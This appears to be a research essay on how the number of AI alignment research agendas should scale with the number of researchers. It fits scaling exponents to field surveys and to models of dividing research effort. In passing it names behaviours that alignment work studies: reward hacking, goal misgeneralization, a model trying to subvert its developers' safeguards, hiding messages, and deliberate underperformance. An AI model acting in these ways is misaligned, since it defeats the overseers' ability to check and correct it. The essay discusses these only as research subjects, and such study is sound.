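# How the number of alignment research agendas should grow with the number of researchers

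## What it means for agendas to grow with the field

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. In their survey of the field, *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trace most alignment failures to two mechanisms. Reward hacking occurs when developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and it scores well on that measure but badly by human standards. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system keeps its skills in new circumstances but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. In the video game CoinRun, for example, a trained agent often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level after researchers moved it elsewhere. Alignment researchers worry about the same kind of error in systems too capable for people to easily correct or stop.

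A few dozen people did alignment research around 2015. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the number in technical AI safety, a slightly wider category, at about 600 in 2025, twice the figure for 2022. Each new researcher can join an existing line of research or help start another, and funders, laboratory managers and mentors influence which they do. How the number of lines of research should change as the number of researchers rises is therefore a practical question about where people and money go, though it needs to be stated carefully.

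### Agendas and the people who work on them

A research agenda is a line of work with a shared method, aim or leader, usually spanning several papers and people. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the notes to an annual survey of the field by the research group Arb Research, uses the term in a similar way. It acknowledges that agendas vary greatly in coherence. Its example of a very coherent one is the Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, which aims to explain what the parts of a neural network compute. A much looser one is "iterative alignment", which adjusts a model's behavior through repeated rounds of training. It has no leader, and most people who work on it don't think of it as an agenda.

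Alignment agendas can involve very different kinds of work. In interpretability, researchers examine the internal workings of trained neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs and whether they contain signs of, say, deception. This work is mostly experimental and needs existing models. In agent foundations, researchers look for mathematical and philosophical accounts of things like agency and decision-making that might help align an AI far more capable than people, and their work consists largely of definitions and proofs. A discouraging result in one of these agendas could leave the other more or less untouched.

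Alignment researchers often describe their field as preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. *Pre-paradigmatic* defines this as lacking a generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* points out that researchers disagree about the problem itself as well as its solutions, which is why the field is organized around particular researchers and organizations, whose agendas start from very different formulations of the problem. Someone who joins an agenda therefore also adopts its view of what needs solving, whereas a newcomer to a settled science can take up the next open question in the textbook and produce an answer that the whole field can use. The number of agendas is thus roughly the number of different guesses about the nature of the problem that the field is pursuing.

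Only viable agendas should count, meaning those with a plausible route to reducing risk and enough people, leadership and money to test it. The *Pragmatic interpretability* entry in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) gives an example of such a route. Researchers apply lightweight interpretability tools to concrete safety problems, which fairly quickly yields monitoring and control tools that help detect hidden goals in a model. Each of these steps is open to doubt, but researchers can check it. A viable agenda may still turn out to be wrong. A promising idea is not yet a viable agenda if nobody has the time to pursue it.

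Headcount means the number of researchers in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. Estimates of it are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates each organization's headcount from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, followed by what its author calls an intuitive guess. The total depends even more on who is counted as part of the field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* puts more than 500 FTEs, "in some sense", on iterative alignment alone, because it includes the teams at most AI companies that train models after the initial stage. Its figure for that one agenda is nearly as large as the other report's entire estimate. Comparing the number of researchers with the number of agendas therefore requires drawing the same boundary around both.

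Researchers also differ in what they can do for an agenda. A research lead can choose its questions and direct other people's work on it, while a research contributor does research or engineering under someone else's direction. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a program that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, uses this distinction in the 2023 memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research*. He argues that a lead has to "own" both a threat model (a view of how AI would come to do harm) and a theory of how the research would prevent that harm, and has to revise them when new kinds of AI appear. Contributors are easier to train or hire. Kidd calls contributors a serial bottleneck and leads a parallel one, meaning that a shortage of contributors slows an agenda, while a shortage of leads limits how many agendas can run at once.

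### Three answers and one exponent

Suppose the field grows tenfold. One answer is that the number of agendas should stay the same, with the new researchers deepening existing work. Another is that the number should grow, but by less than tenfold, so that each agenda also has more researchers. The third is that the number of agendas should also grow tenfold, which would keep teams the same size.

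A single formula covers all of these. Let H be the headcount and N the number of agendas, and write

N = cH^β

where c is a constant that sets how many agendas a field of a given size has, and the scaling exponent β sets how fast that number rises as the field grows. At β = 0 the number of agendas is fixed, at β = 1 it grows in proportion, and values in between give slower growth. Average team size is H/N. The notation has a precedent in the study of science. *A Triple Helix Model of Medical Innovation* (2015) borrows it from linguistics, where Heaps' law relates the number of different words in a body of text to its total length, and uses β to measure how the variety of subject headings in an area of medical research depends on the area's volume.

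If a field of 60 people, with 10 on each of 6 agendas, grows to 600 people, the number of agendas rises by a factor of 10^β. If all teams are the same size, the three answers give the following results.

| β | Agendas | People per agenda | New agendas | Newcomers in new agendas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 0 of 540 |
| 0.5 | about 19 | about 32 | about 13 | about 410 of 540 |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 54 | 540 of 540 |

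In the middle row, the six original agendas more than triple in size, yet roughly three quarters of the newcomers end up in agendas that did not exist before. Researchers can therefore found many new agendas even when the number of agendas grows more slowly than headcount.

The formula also gives the number of recruits who arrive for each new agenda, which is the average team size divided by β. With β = 0.5, the field in the example starts a new agenda for every 20 recruits at first, when teams have 10 people, and one for about every 63 by the end, when teams have 32. With β = 1, it starts one for every 10 recruits throughout. If headcount rises by 20 percent a year, β = 0.5 means that the number of agendas rises by a little under 10 percent a year.

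β can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Teams shrink as the field grows if β is above 1. If β is negative, agendas disappear or merge while people keep arriving, as one might expect if a preparadigmatic field found its paradigm. β can also change over time. A young field could add agendas almost as fast as people and later stop adding agendas, in which case a single exponent fitted to the whole period would describe neither phase well.

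The average also hides how much agendas differ in size. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists estimated sizes ranging from 1–5 FTEs for an agenda that looks for the brain circuits behind human social instincts to 100–200 for reverse engineering neural networks. A field could keep its average at 10 with one agenda of several hundred people and many agendas of one person each, but the last row of the example would then be a poor description of how its researchers work.

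### How finely to divide the field

All of this assumes that agendas can be counted, and the count depends on where one draws the lines between them. Ji and colleagues divide alignment research and practice into four areas. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide for grant applicants, describes 21 research areas in technical AI safety. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, warns that the selection leans toward what its grant evaluators know and is not an objective ranking of importance. The table in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has 74 agendas under seven headings, and 14 of those agendas are kinds of interpretability, which appeared above as a single agenda. These lists differ somewhat in scope, but most of the gap between 4 and 74 comes from how finely they divide the field.

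Researchers who measure science have the same trouble with research topics. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (Sjögårde and Ahlgren, 2018) sorts about 31 million publications into groups according to which ones cite which. The sorting program has a resolution setting that can be changed to give fewer, larger groups or more, smaller ones. To choose a setting, Sjögårde and Ahlgren treat the reference list of a review paper as a sample of publications that belong together, and look for the resolution whose groups best match such lists. They still hold that no single classification suits every purpose.

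How finely agendas are divided has little effect on β, provided the division is equally fine at both dates. β is the logarithm of the growth in agendas divided by the logarithm of the growth in headcount. If agendas go from 6 to 19 while headcount rises tenfold, β is 0.5. An observer who splits every agenda in two at both dates counts 12 and then 38, and also gets 0.5. But an observer who uses the coarse division at the start and the fine one at the end counts 6 and then 38, and gets 0.8. That change in labeling moves β more than halfway from square-root growth (0.5) to strict proportion (1).

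The opposite error is to miss growth because the list of categories is fixed. *Professional diversity and the productivity of cities* (Bettencourt, Samaniego and Youn, 2012) counted the distinct occupations in US metropolitan areas and found that the number rose with total employment and then leveled off. With coarser official lists of occupations, the number leveled off again, each time near the length of the list, so the plateau was an artifact of the classification. With that effect removed, the number of occupations grew as employment to the power 0.84 at every level of detail, which means a city with twice the jobs has about 1.8 times the occupations. That exponent can't be assumed to hold for research fields, but the classification problem applies to them too. If someone sorts every new alignment paper into the same 21 areas, the number of agendas they count will eventually stop growing,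 whatever researchers are doing.

Real surveys of alignment are exposed to both errors. The 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety split and merged many agendas, replaced the top-level division used in 2024, and describes the result as specific to that year. It also gathered some 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, partly because the field had grown and partly because the search was more thorough. More entries in a new edition therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the number of agendas has grown.

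How finely to divide agendas depends on what the count is for. One reason Kidd gives for wanting many agendas is that they should have "decorrelated failure modes", meaning that whatever makes one fail should not make the rest fail. For that purpose, the 14 kinds of interpretability count as fewer than 14 agendas, since several would fail together if networks turned out to contain little that people can read. For deciding who needs a supervisor or a grant, the finer division is probably better, because different people lead the different kinds and a newcomer joins a particular one.

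### What β has been and what it should be

How agendas scale with researchers is both a descriptive and a normative question. The descriptive question is what β has been, which one could estimate from the history of the field with a consistent way of counting researchers and agendas. The normative question is what β should be if the aim is to reduce the risk from AI as much as possible. A measured β doesn't settle the normative question, because the same value can have good or bad causes. If agendas multiplied in step with headcount, this may be because there were many good ideas and too few people to pursue them, or because founding a new agenda brought more prestige than joining an existing one. If agendas did not multiply, funders may have chosen well, or they may have kept backing the teams they already knew. History can still inform the normative question by showing which constraints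 were real. For example, an ideal β of 1 is of little use to a field that has nobody to lead the new agendas.

Kidd's memo argues that alignment research "should be parallelized more", partly because there may not be enough time for the existing teams to work through the problem in sequence, and because organizations that outgrow their capacity to manage research lose focus. Strictly, this is a claim about the level of N, and it doesn't imply that β should be high. Someone could believe that the field had half as many agendas as it needed in 2023, and so that c was too low, but still think that agendas should grow more slowly than headcount once that shortfall is corrected. Someone else could find the present number about right and want every later increase in staff to go into new agendas. The two would give a funder opposite advice in the first year, and might have swapped positions five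 years later.

Scholars have built formal models of how to divide researchers among approaches since 1961, but for alignment the choice of β depends mostly on four considerations. The first is diminishing returns, or how quickly the extra chance of success from one more researcher falls as an agenda grows. The second is the effort spent or progress lost on coordination, both in keeping members of a large team informed of one another's work and in keeping the results of many small agendas compatible. The third is the supply of research leads, because every new agenda needs at least one person who can direct it, and in the example above β = 1 requires 54 new agendas while β = 0.5 requires 13. The fourth is how many viable agendas there are to find, and whether the sixtieth would be anywhere near as promising as the sixth.

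## Counts of researchers and agendas, 2015 to 2026

Two public sources come close to providing the counts needed to estimate β for alignment. In 2022 and again in 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated the number of people and organizations working in technical AI safety, but did not count agendas. The Shallow Reviews have listed the field's agendas every year since 2023, with guesses at how many people work on each but no total for the field. Any estimate of β therefore combines two sources that define the field differently.

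### How many people

In 2022, McAleese estimated that there were about 300 FTEs in technical AI safety. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he estimated 604 at 67 active organizations. Exponential curves fitted to his figures for 2010 to 2025 rise by 21 percent a year for people and 24 percent for organizations. His 2022 and 2025 estimates alone imply that the number of people grew by about 26 percent a year. A curve he fitted in 2022 predicted 484 people for 2025, about 20 percent below his 2025 estimate.

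McAleese built the total from a list of organizations, giving each a founding year and a single headcount. Headcounts are much harder to judge from public sources for large AI companies than for small nonprofits, because the companies' safety researchers sit among thousands of other staff. For these companies, he tried to infer the number of full-time safety researchers from their research agendas and papers. He estimated 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Some readers were surprised at how low these figures were, and one thought that DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he might be undercounting, and that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. For OpenAI, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists 80 people in one safety group, but warns that many of them work on preventing offensive language and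 copyright violations.

The estimates for earlier years are weaker still. McAleese had one headcount per organization and applied it to every year since the organization's founding, so the estimates include 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year the company started. The total for 2015 is about 50, more than half of them at DeepMind. A reader who was around the field at the time remembered at most 30 people researching existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

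In 2022 McAleese had used a different rule, under which each organization began with one person and grew linearly to its current size. Another reader noticed that his estimate for 2016 had since risen from under 50 to over 100, and suspected that each new survey was finding people who had already been in the field for years. If that pattern continued, the reader suggested, the true number for 2025 was probably 50 to 100 percent higher than the estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to the longer list of organizations and partly to the new rule. Only the longer list is evidence that earlier surveys missed people, so the reader's correction is probably too large, though the current list very likely still misses some. The 2024 reviewers remarked that parts of AI safety had become mainstream, which made it hard to find everyone who doesn't post on the forums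 where the field developed.

Totals in the thousands mostly come from a wider definition of who counts as an alignment researcher. The largest disputed group is the post-training staff counted under iterative alignment. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* puts this group at more than 500 people, while the 2023 edition put it at about 1,000 and the 2024 edition at more than 1,000. This workforce probably did not halve while the AI industry was expanding, so the drop more likely reflects how rough the guesses are. The 2025 review's estimates for its other agendas add up to between 1,100 and 2,900 people, though this counts anyone who works on several agendas several times.

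Including academics and part-timers can raise the total further. For the 2025 edition, the reviewers collected every preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. Counting everyone who wrote one would give a far bigger field than counting the staff of safety organizations. In 2023, interpretability work at the research collective EleutherAI had about 12 full-time people and about 50 part-time volunteers.

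If the field kept growing at 21 to 26 percent a year, extrapolating from McAleese's 2025 count gives about 730 to 760 people in 2026. A broader count that includes post-training staff and people who publish in the wider academic literature could defensibly be several thousand.

### Organizations as a stand-in for agendas

Organizations are easier to count than agendas, and β for them can be calculated directly from McAleese's growth rates. If the number of organizations grew 24 percent and the number of people grew 21 percent, β is ln 1.24 / ln 1.21 = 1.13, and the average organization shrank. But his two headcounts imply that the number of people grew 26 percent, in which case β is 0.92 and the average organization grew.

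A more basic problem with the 1.13 is that it assumes organizations never change size. The field can then gain people only by gaining organizations, so the two will rise more or less together whatever happened in reality, and β can differ from 1 only if newer organizations are larger or smaller than older ones. In McAleese's table they are somewhat smaller. The 30 organizations that started in 2023 or later average about 8 people, against 10 for the 36 older ones that are still active. (That makes 66 active organizations, one fewer than the total he reports.) We therefore can't tell from his figures whether existing teams absorbed many of the new researchers.

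The founding dates in the table show how much depends on this rule. Going by those dates, the field had 39 organizations at the end of 2022, including three that have since closed, and 66 in 2025. The value of β depends on the headcount assumed for 2022.

| Source of the 2022 headcount | People in 2022 | β, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 team sizes applied to 2022 | 386 | 1.17 |
| McAleese's estimate at the time | 300 | 0.75 |
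| Every organization grows steadily from one person | about 160 | 0.39 |

The bottom row is almost certainly too low, since some organizations start with a full team and then stay the same size. The top row is probably too high, because it assumes no growth at all in organizations like Anthropic. In the middle row, the 300 people and the 39 organizations come from different surveys, since McAleese's 2022 list had only 20 technical organizations, partly because he put independent researchers and many academics into a single group. His two published lists, with 20 organizations and then 67, give a β of 1.7, but much of that increase comes from organizations that already existed in 2022. At best, the table narrows β to roughly 0.4 to 1.2.

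The result over ten years is similar. Five of the organizations in the table existed in 2015. If the field had 50 people then, β for 2015 to 2025 is 1.04. If it had 30, β is 0.86, and a smaller number would lower it further. One person's recollection of who was in the field in 2015 can therefore move β from just above 1 to clearly below it.

Even a perfect count of organizations would not reliably show how many agendas there are. Anthropic is one row in McAleese's table, but the 2025 reviewers name 13 safety-related teams there, working on topics as different as interpretability, model character and model welfare. An agenda can also span many organizations. One example is AI control, the search for ways to get useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its developers' safeguards. The reviewers list people working on it at Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute,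 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

These mismatches bias β in opposite directions. When a large company starts a new line of work, it adds an agenda without adding an organization. When several start-ups enter the same area, the number of organizations may grow faster than the number of agendas. Of the 15 organizations in the table that date from 2024, McAleese classes six as interpretability. These six could count as six new agendas, or as one or two, depending on how finely one divides interpretability.

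### Three annual lists of agendas

The Shallow Reviews come closer to counting agendas, though the reviewers acknowledge that the unit is loose. In 2024 they called an agenda "an odd unit", because it can be larger than one team and researchers often work on more than one agenda. They also left out exploratory work that had no manifesto. The 2023 edition included an agenda if the reviewers had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. In 2024 they described their criterion as "vibes", meaning whether the work seemed relevant to them. They spent about an hour on each entry that year and about two hours in 2025.

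Counting only the entries on particular topics gives 49 agendas in 2023, 46 in 2024 and 74 in 2025. This leaves out profiles of organizations that pursue several topics, of which the three editions have 6, 15 and 5. The counts include some entries that the reviewers hesitate to call agendas, such as iterative alignment, which they label a "non-agenda" in 2024, and the collection of strange model behaviors, which they describe as an input to other people's research.

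Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety puts the field's growth at around 20 percent a year. The following values combine that rate with the counts.

| Editions compared | Number of agendas | β |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 49, then 46 | −0.35 |
| 2024 and 2025 | 46, then 74 | 2.6 |
| 2023 and 2025 | 49, then 74 | 1.13 |
| 2023 and 2025, with two groups of split entries recombined | 49, then 59 | 0.51 |

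The top two rows are not credible. They would mean that the field lost agendas while it gained people, then a year later added agendas three times as fast as it added people. The third row looks more reasonable and happens to match the figure for organizations, but it comes from the same lists. Including the organization profiles would lower its value to 0.99.

Much of the jump in 2025 came from relabeling. The 2024 edition has one entry for tests of what models can do and whether they behave safely, with more than 100 people, and another for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The 2025 edition has 12 entries for these topics, including separate ones for tests of whether a model can copy itself, help build weapons of mass destruction, hide messages in its output or deliberately underperform. Some of this research was new, but the 2024 entry for tests already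 lists papers on underperformance, scheming and knowledge useful for making weapons. The reviewers also split iterative alignment from one entry into six. Recombining just these two groups reduces the 2025 total from 74 to 59, as shown in the last row of the table. If headcount grew by 26 percent a year instead of 20, the value in that row would fall from 0.51 to 0.40.

The reviewers also merged entries, so 59 should not be treated as the true figure. In 2024 they listed Cadenza Labs, a group that develops methods for detecting dishonesty from a model's internal workings, separately from indirect ways of catching deception. By 2025 they had put both kinds of work under lie and deception detectors. The reviewers describe their newer agendas as "less charisma-based and more about solution type", so an entry that once stood for a particular group may now cover everyone who uses a similar method.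 This lowers the count wherever several groups were doing similar work.

A wider search also raised the total. For the 2025 edition, the reviewers gathered about 2.7 times as many links as in 2024, far more than 20 percent growth in researchers could explain. That edition has a new section on training data, with five agendas that include filtering out harmful material and defending against people who tamper with the data, but some of this research may have begun earlier.

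We can roughly correct for the growth in search effort by measuring how agendas grew relative to links, as in Heaps' law. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of agendas grew as the number of links to the power 0.48. If links had risen by only 20 percent, in line with the field, this relationship would have given about 50 agendas in 2025 rather than 74, and β would be 0.48. The same calculation for 2023 to 2025 gives 0.30. It assumes that agendas turn up in a search the way new words turn up in a text, which is a generous assumption because the reviewers decide where one agenda ends and the next begins. Still, the calculation shows that search effort growing faster than the field could account for most of the apparent increase.

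The lists are therefore compatible with both a β of about 0.3 and one slightly above 1. The easiest corrections all lower β, which is weak evidence that the number of agendas grew more slowly than the number of researchers between 2023 and 2025. The evidence is weak because there are only three editions, each with a different classification, and nobody has yet sorted all three years of research by a single scheme.

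### Agendas that came and went

Net counts don't show how many agendas start and stop. The total fell only from 49 in the 2023 edition to 46 in the 2024 edition, but about a fifth of the list changed. Matching the entries shows that ten of the 2023 agendas had no counterpart in 2024, and ten of the 2024 agendas were new. Mergers and one change of category account for the other differences between the lists.

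Of the ten agendas that disappeared, six had size estimates in 2023, and none of those six had more than four people. In one, a single researcher was trying to find out whether certain models learn to do reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) within their context. In another, two people were trying to define disempowerment mathematically. Agendas this small can end because one person takes another job or a grant runs out, so their disappearance doesn't necessarily mean that the ideas failed.

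An agenda's disappearance from the list also doesn't always mean that the work stopped. In 2024 the reviewers moved Anthropic's "externalised reasoning oversight" to a list of agendas with no public output that year. It aimed to have models reason in plain language so that people could check the reasoning for signs of danger. The 2025 edition lists much the same idea as chain-of-thought monitoring, with an estimated 10 to 100 people and work from several companies. Anyone who compared only these two editions would have counted one agenda ending and another starting.

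The 2024 edition initially left out Steven Byrnes's research on human social instincts by accident, and the reviewers added it after Byrnes pointed this out in a comment. Byrnes was the only person working on the agenda, so this one oversight would have removed it from the data.

The reviewers also keep a "Graveyard" of work they know to be inactive, but it mostly lists teams that have closed. The 2024 Graveyard includes the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), some of whose members went on working on alignment elsewhere. It also lists the name of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had set out to build an automated alignment researcher. A reader objected that the whole team had gone, not just its name. A reviewer replied that others in the community were still pursuing the agenda, and the reader agreed.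 Some agendas are dropped from the review without being listed in the Graveyard. The 2024 edition has entries for a project to define an AI's goal in fully formal mathematics and for another to formalize the boundaries between agents and their surroundings, but the 2025 edition lists neither, even in its Graveyard.

New agendas can grow quickly. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave much more broadly. The 2025 review calls it a new agenda that "quickly led to a stream of exciting work", lists 17 outputs and estimates that 10 to 50 people work on it. It is already larger than most agendas that have been on the lists since 2023.

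With this turnover, a field needs new agendas even if β is zero. If a fifth of agendas end each year, a field with 50 has to start about ten a year to keep the number constant. It needs people to lead those ten, although some may be researchers whose previous agenda has just ended. The one-fifth figure comes from a single pair of editions and depends on judgments about which entries correspond. The 2025 reclassification was too extensive to allow a comparable figure for the following year.

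### How large a typical agenda is

The organizations in McAleese's table have an average of about 9 people and a median of 5. A few large organizations raise the average. The six largest have 210 of the 604 people, more than a third, while the 38 organizations with five people or fewer have 128. As a result, the median researcher works at an organization of 15 people, three times the size of the median organization.

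The figures for agendas are much less consistent. The median agenda had 4 people in 2023, between 5 and 6 in 2024 and 30 in 2025, taking the midpoint wherever the reviewers give a range. The field didn't grow nearly fast enough for teams to become five times larger in a year. The reviewers switched from listing particular groups to listing types of solution, so each entry covers more people, and many people now appear in several entries. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at DeepMind, is listed under at least four agendas in 2025.

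Averages don't help much either. Dividing McAleese's 604 people by the 74 agendas gives about 8 people per agenda, while averaging the reviewers' estimates gives between 18 and 46. The gap comes partly from double counting and partly from the reviewers' wider definition of the field, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two.

A safer approach is to follow agendas that kept roughly the same identity through all three editions.

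| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human social instincts as a model for AI | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions (whether different minds form the same concepts) | about 2 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Developmental interpretability (how structure forms during training) | 10 | 10 or more | 10–50 |
| AI control | about 10 | 9 | 5–50 |
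| Activation engineering (steering a model by altering its internal signals) | about 20 | 10 or more | 20–100 |
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | about 80 | 100 or more | 100–200 |

The three agendas at the top are mainly theoretical and stayed very small. The four below them are mainly experimental, and the upper ends of their ranges rose a good deal, although for three of them the lower end is no higher than the 2023 figure. The AI control entry also covers more organizations in 2025 than in 2023, when it described one group's work. These seven agendas all survived for three years, so they are not a fair sample of the field, which also includes agendas that closed. They still suggest that established experimental agendas took in some of the new researchers, and assuming a fixed size for every organization rules out that kind of growth.

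## Models of dividing researchers among approaches, from 1961

Counts of people and agendas show roughly where alignment's new researchers went, but not where they should have gone. Since about 1960, economists and philosophers of science have modeled how to divide researchers in any field among several approaches to the same problem to get the best chance of solving it. Most of these models hold the number of researchers fixed, but we can find the β they imply by solving the same model for a small field and then for a large one.

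### Paying for more than one approach

The economist Richard Nelson developed the case for parallel research at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, and published it in a widely read 1961 article. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) sets out the article's main example. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft and has several designs, but doesn't know which are good. A prototype of any design costs $10 million and shows whether the design is good, which has a probability of 0.4, or poor. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million, and finishing a poor one costs another $100 million.

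With one prototype, the expected total cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million. With two, the chance that at least one design is good rises to 0.64, and the expected total falls to $88 million, even though the Air Force pays for a prototype it then abandons. A third prototype raises the total to $90.8 million but saves time. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three is the best number.

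The saving comes from learning, before most of the money is spent, which design to finish. In an earlier memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), Nelson recommended parallel projects when the advance sought is large, when it is very uncertain which alternative is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Alignment meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on how well a small team's early results predict an agenda's eventual success.

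Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the Air Force builds a second prototype only when the first is poor, and a third only when the second is poor, the expected cost is $80.4 million. This approach costs less than any parallel plan but takes longer. The case for pursuing many agendas at once therefore depends partly on time being short.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher formulated the problem in a way that much later work has used or criticized. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), he imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so everyone chooses it, and they never find the structure because only model-building could have revealed it. Each chemist chose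 sensibly, but the community would have done better if some of them had built models.

Suppose a field has H people, of whom n use the first method and the rest use the second. Let p1(n) be the chance that the first method succeeds and p2(H − n) the chance that the second does. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that they can't both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two. If one more person would add two percentage points to one method's chance and one point to the other's, someone should switch to the method with the larger gain. The best split is where the marginal returns are equal, unless one method is so much better that everyone should use it.

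In Kitcher's simplest case, each method's chance is P(1 − e^(−kn)). P is the ceiling that the chance approaches as more people join, and k is how quickly it gets there. Setting the marginal returns equal gives

n = H/2 + ln(P1/P2)/(2k)

If the ceilings are 0.6 and 0.3 and k is 0.1, a field of seven or fewer should put everyone on the better method. In any larger field, the better method should have about seven more people than the other, so a field of 100 should split about 53 to 47. The split is nearly even, although the second method is only half as promising, because the first already has so many people that one more would hardly help it.

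Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve little and returns then rise quickly before leveling off. If the field has no more people than one method can use, they should all work on the better method, but if it has enough for both, they should divide. Concentrating on one method can therefore be right for a small field and become a mistake as the field grows, even if the methods have not changed.

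Researchers don't have to be selfless to divide themselves well among methods. If they compete for a prize, crowding on the better method gives some of them a reason to leave it. In the example with 100 people, about two thirds would end up on the better method. That is more than the ideal 53, but it lowers the community's chance of success only from about 89.4 to 88.8 percent. This can fail when a method needs a critical mass of researchers, because one person who switches to it achieves nothing alone. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole team at once.

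### From the best team size to β

To get β from a model like this, we have to let the number of agendas vary as well as the number of people. The following example is an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience rather than estimated from data. Suppose that an agenda with n people succeeds with chance

p(n) = 0.1(1 − e^(−(n−3)/10)) for n above 3

and has no chance with three people or fewer. This is Kitcher's simplest curve with a ceiling of 10 percent and a start-up cost of three people, who might spend their time working out the basic ideas, building tools and raising money. Without a start-up cost, the model would favor making every agenda as small as possible.

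Assume first that there are plenty of agendas, that they are all equally good, and that they succeed or fail independently. The best team size is then close to the one that gives the highest chance of success per person, p(n)/n. Setting the derivative of that ratio to zero gives

e^u = u + 1.3, where u = (n − 3)/10

The solution is u ≈ 0.69, or n ≈ 9.9. Maximizing the exact chance that at least one agenda succeeds gives n ≈ 10.1. A team of 10 has a 5 percent chance of success.

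A field of 60 people should therefore have 6 agendas, which give it a 27 percent chance of at least one success. A single team of 60 would have a 10 percent chance, and 12 teams of 5 would have a 20 percent chance. A field of 600 should have about 60 agendas, which give it a 95 percent chance. If it kept to 6 agendas with 100 people on each, its chance would be only 47 percent. Since the best team size doesn't depend on the size of the field, β is 1. Doubling the start-up cost to 6 people would raise the best team size to about 15. This would lower c in N = cH^β, and so reduce the number of agendas at every field size, but β would still be 1.

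Agendas are unlikely to be equally good, so we rank them from most to least promising and multiply the ceiling of agenda i by q_i, with q_1 = 1. Each agenda's chance is at most 0.1, so we can approximate the field's chance by summing its agendas' chances. The best division of people among N agendas must then meet two conditions.

The marginal return has to be the same in every agenda, as in Kitcher's model. This means that q_i e^(−(n_i−3)/10) is the same for all of them, so

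n_i = n_N + 10 ln(q_i/q_N)

The last agenda also has to be worth opening, which means that its people must achieve at least as much there as they would by joining the other teams. At the point where it is just worth opening, its average return equals its marginal return. This leads to the same equation as before, because q_N cancels out. The last agenda should therefore have about 10 people however unpromising it is, and the better ones should have more. Adding up all the teams gives

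H ≈ 10N + 10[ln(q_1/q_N) + ln(q_2/q_N) + … + ln(q_N/q_N)]

The first term is the basic team each agenda needs, and the second is the extra people the better agendas should get. β depends on how fast the second term grows.

If quality falls as a power of rank, q_i = i^(−a), the sum in brackets is approximately aN. Then H ≈ (10 + 10a)N, and the number of agendas still grows nearly in proportion to headcount. If a = 1, the second agenda is half as promising as the first, the third is a third as promising, and so on. The best number of agendas is then 4 for 60 people and 31 for 600, and the average team in a very large field has about 20 people.

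The result is different if quality falls by a constant factor. When each agenda is 0.8 times as promising as the one before, each team should have about 2.2 more people than the next one down, and the formula becomes

H ≈ 10N + 1.12N(N − 1)

The formula gives 53 people for 4 agendas and 72 for 5, so a field of 60 should have about 4, with teams of roughly 18, 16, 14 and 12. It gives 573 people for 19 agendas and 625 for 20, so a field of 600 should have about 19, with 52 people on the best and 11 or 12 on the last. As the field grows, the N² term dominates, so N grows as the square root of H and β approaches 0.5.

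The table compares several patterns. I​t uses the exact chance that at least one agenda succeeds.

| How promise falls down the list | Agendas for 60 people | Agendas for 600 people | β from 60 to 600 | β in a very large field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fall | 6 | about 60 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 4 | 31 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Each 0.9 times the one before | 5 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Each 0.8 times the one before | 4 | 19 | 0.68 | 0.5 |
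| Each 0.5 times the one before | 3 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Only 12 agendas, all equally good | 6 | 12 | 0.30 | 0 |

In the last row, the list of possible agendas is finite. The field opens new agendas in proportion to its size until it has all 12, and after that every recruit has to join an existing one.

With the factor of 0.8, β falls from 0.68 between 60 and 600 people to 0.56 between 600 and 6,000. A field of 6,000 should have 69 agendas, but the ones added after 600 people achieve almost nothing. The field's chance of success is 19 percent with 60 people and 39 percent with 600, and no number of people could raise it above about 40 percent. The sixty-ninth agenda has a ceiling of roughly one in 40 million. The formula gives the best way to divide 6,000 people, but a funder who believed these numbers would have stopped hiring long before the field grew that large.

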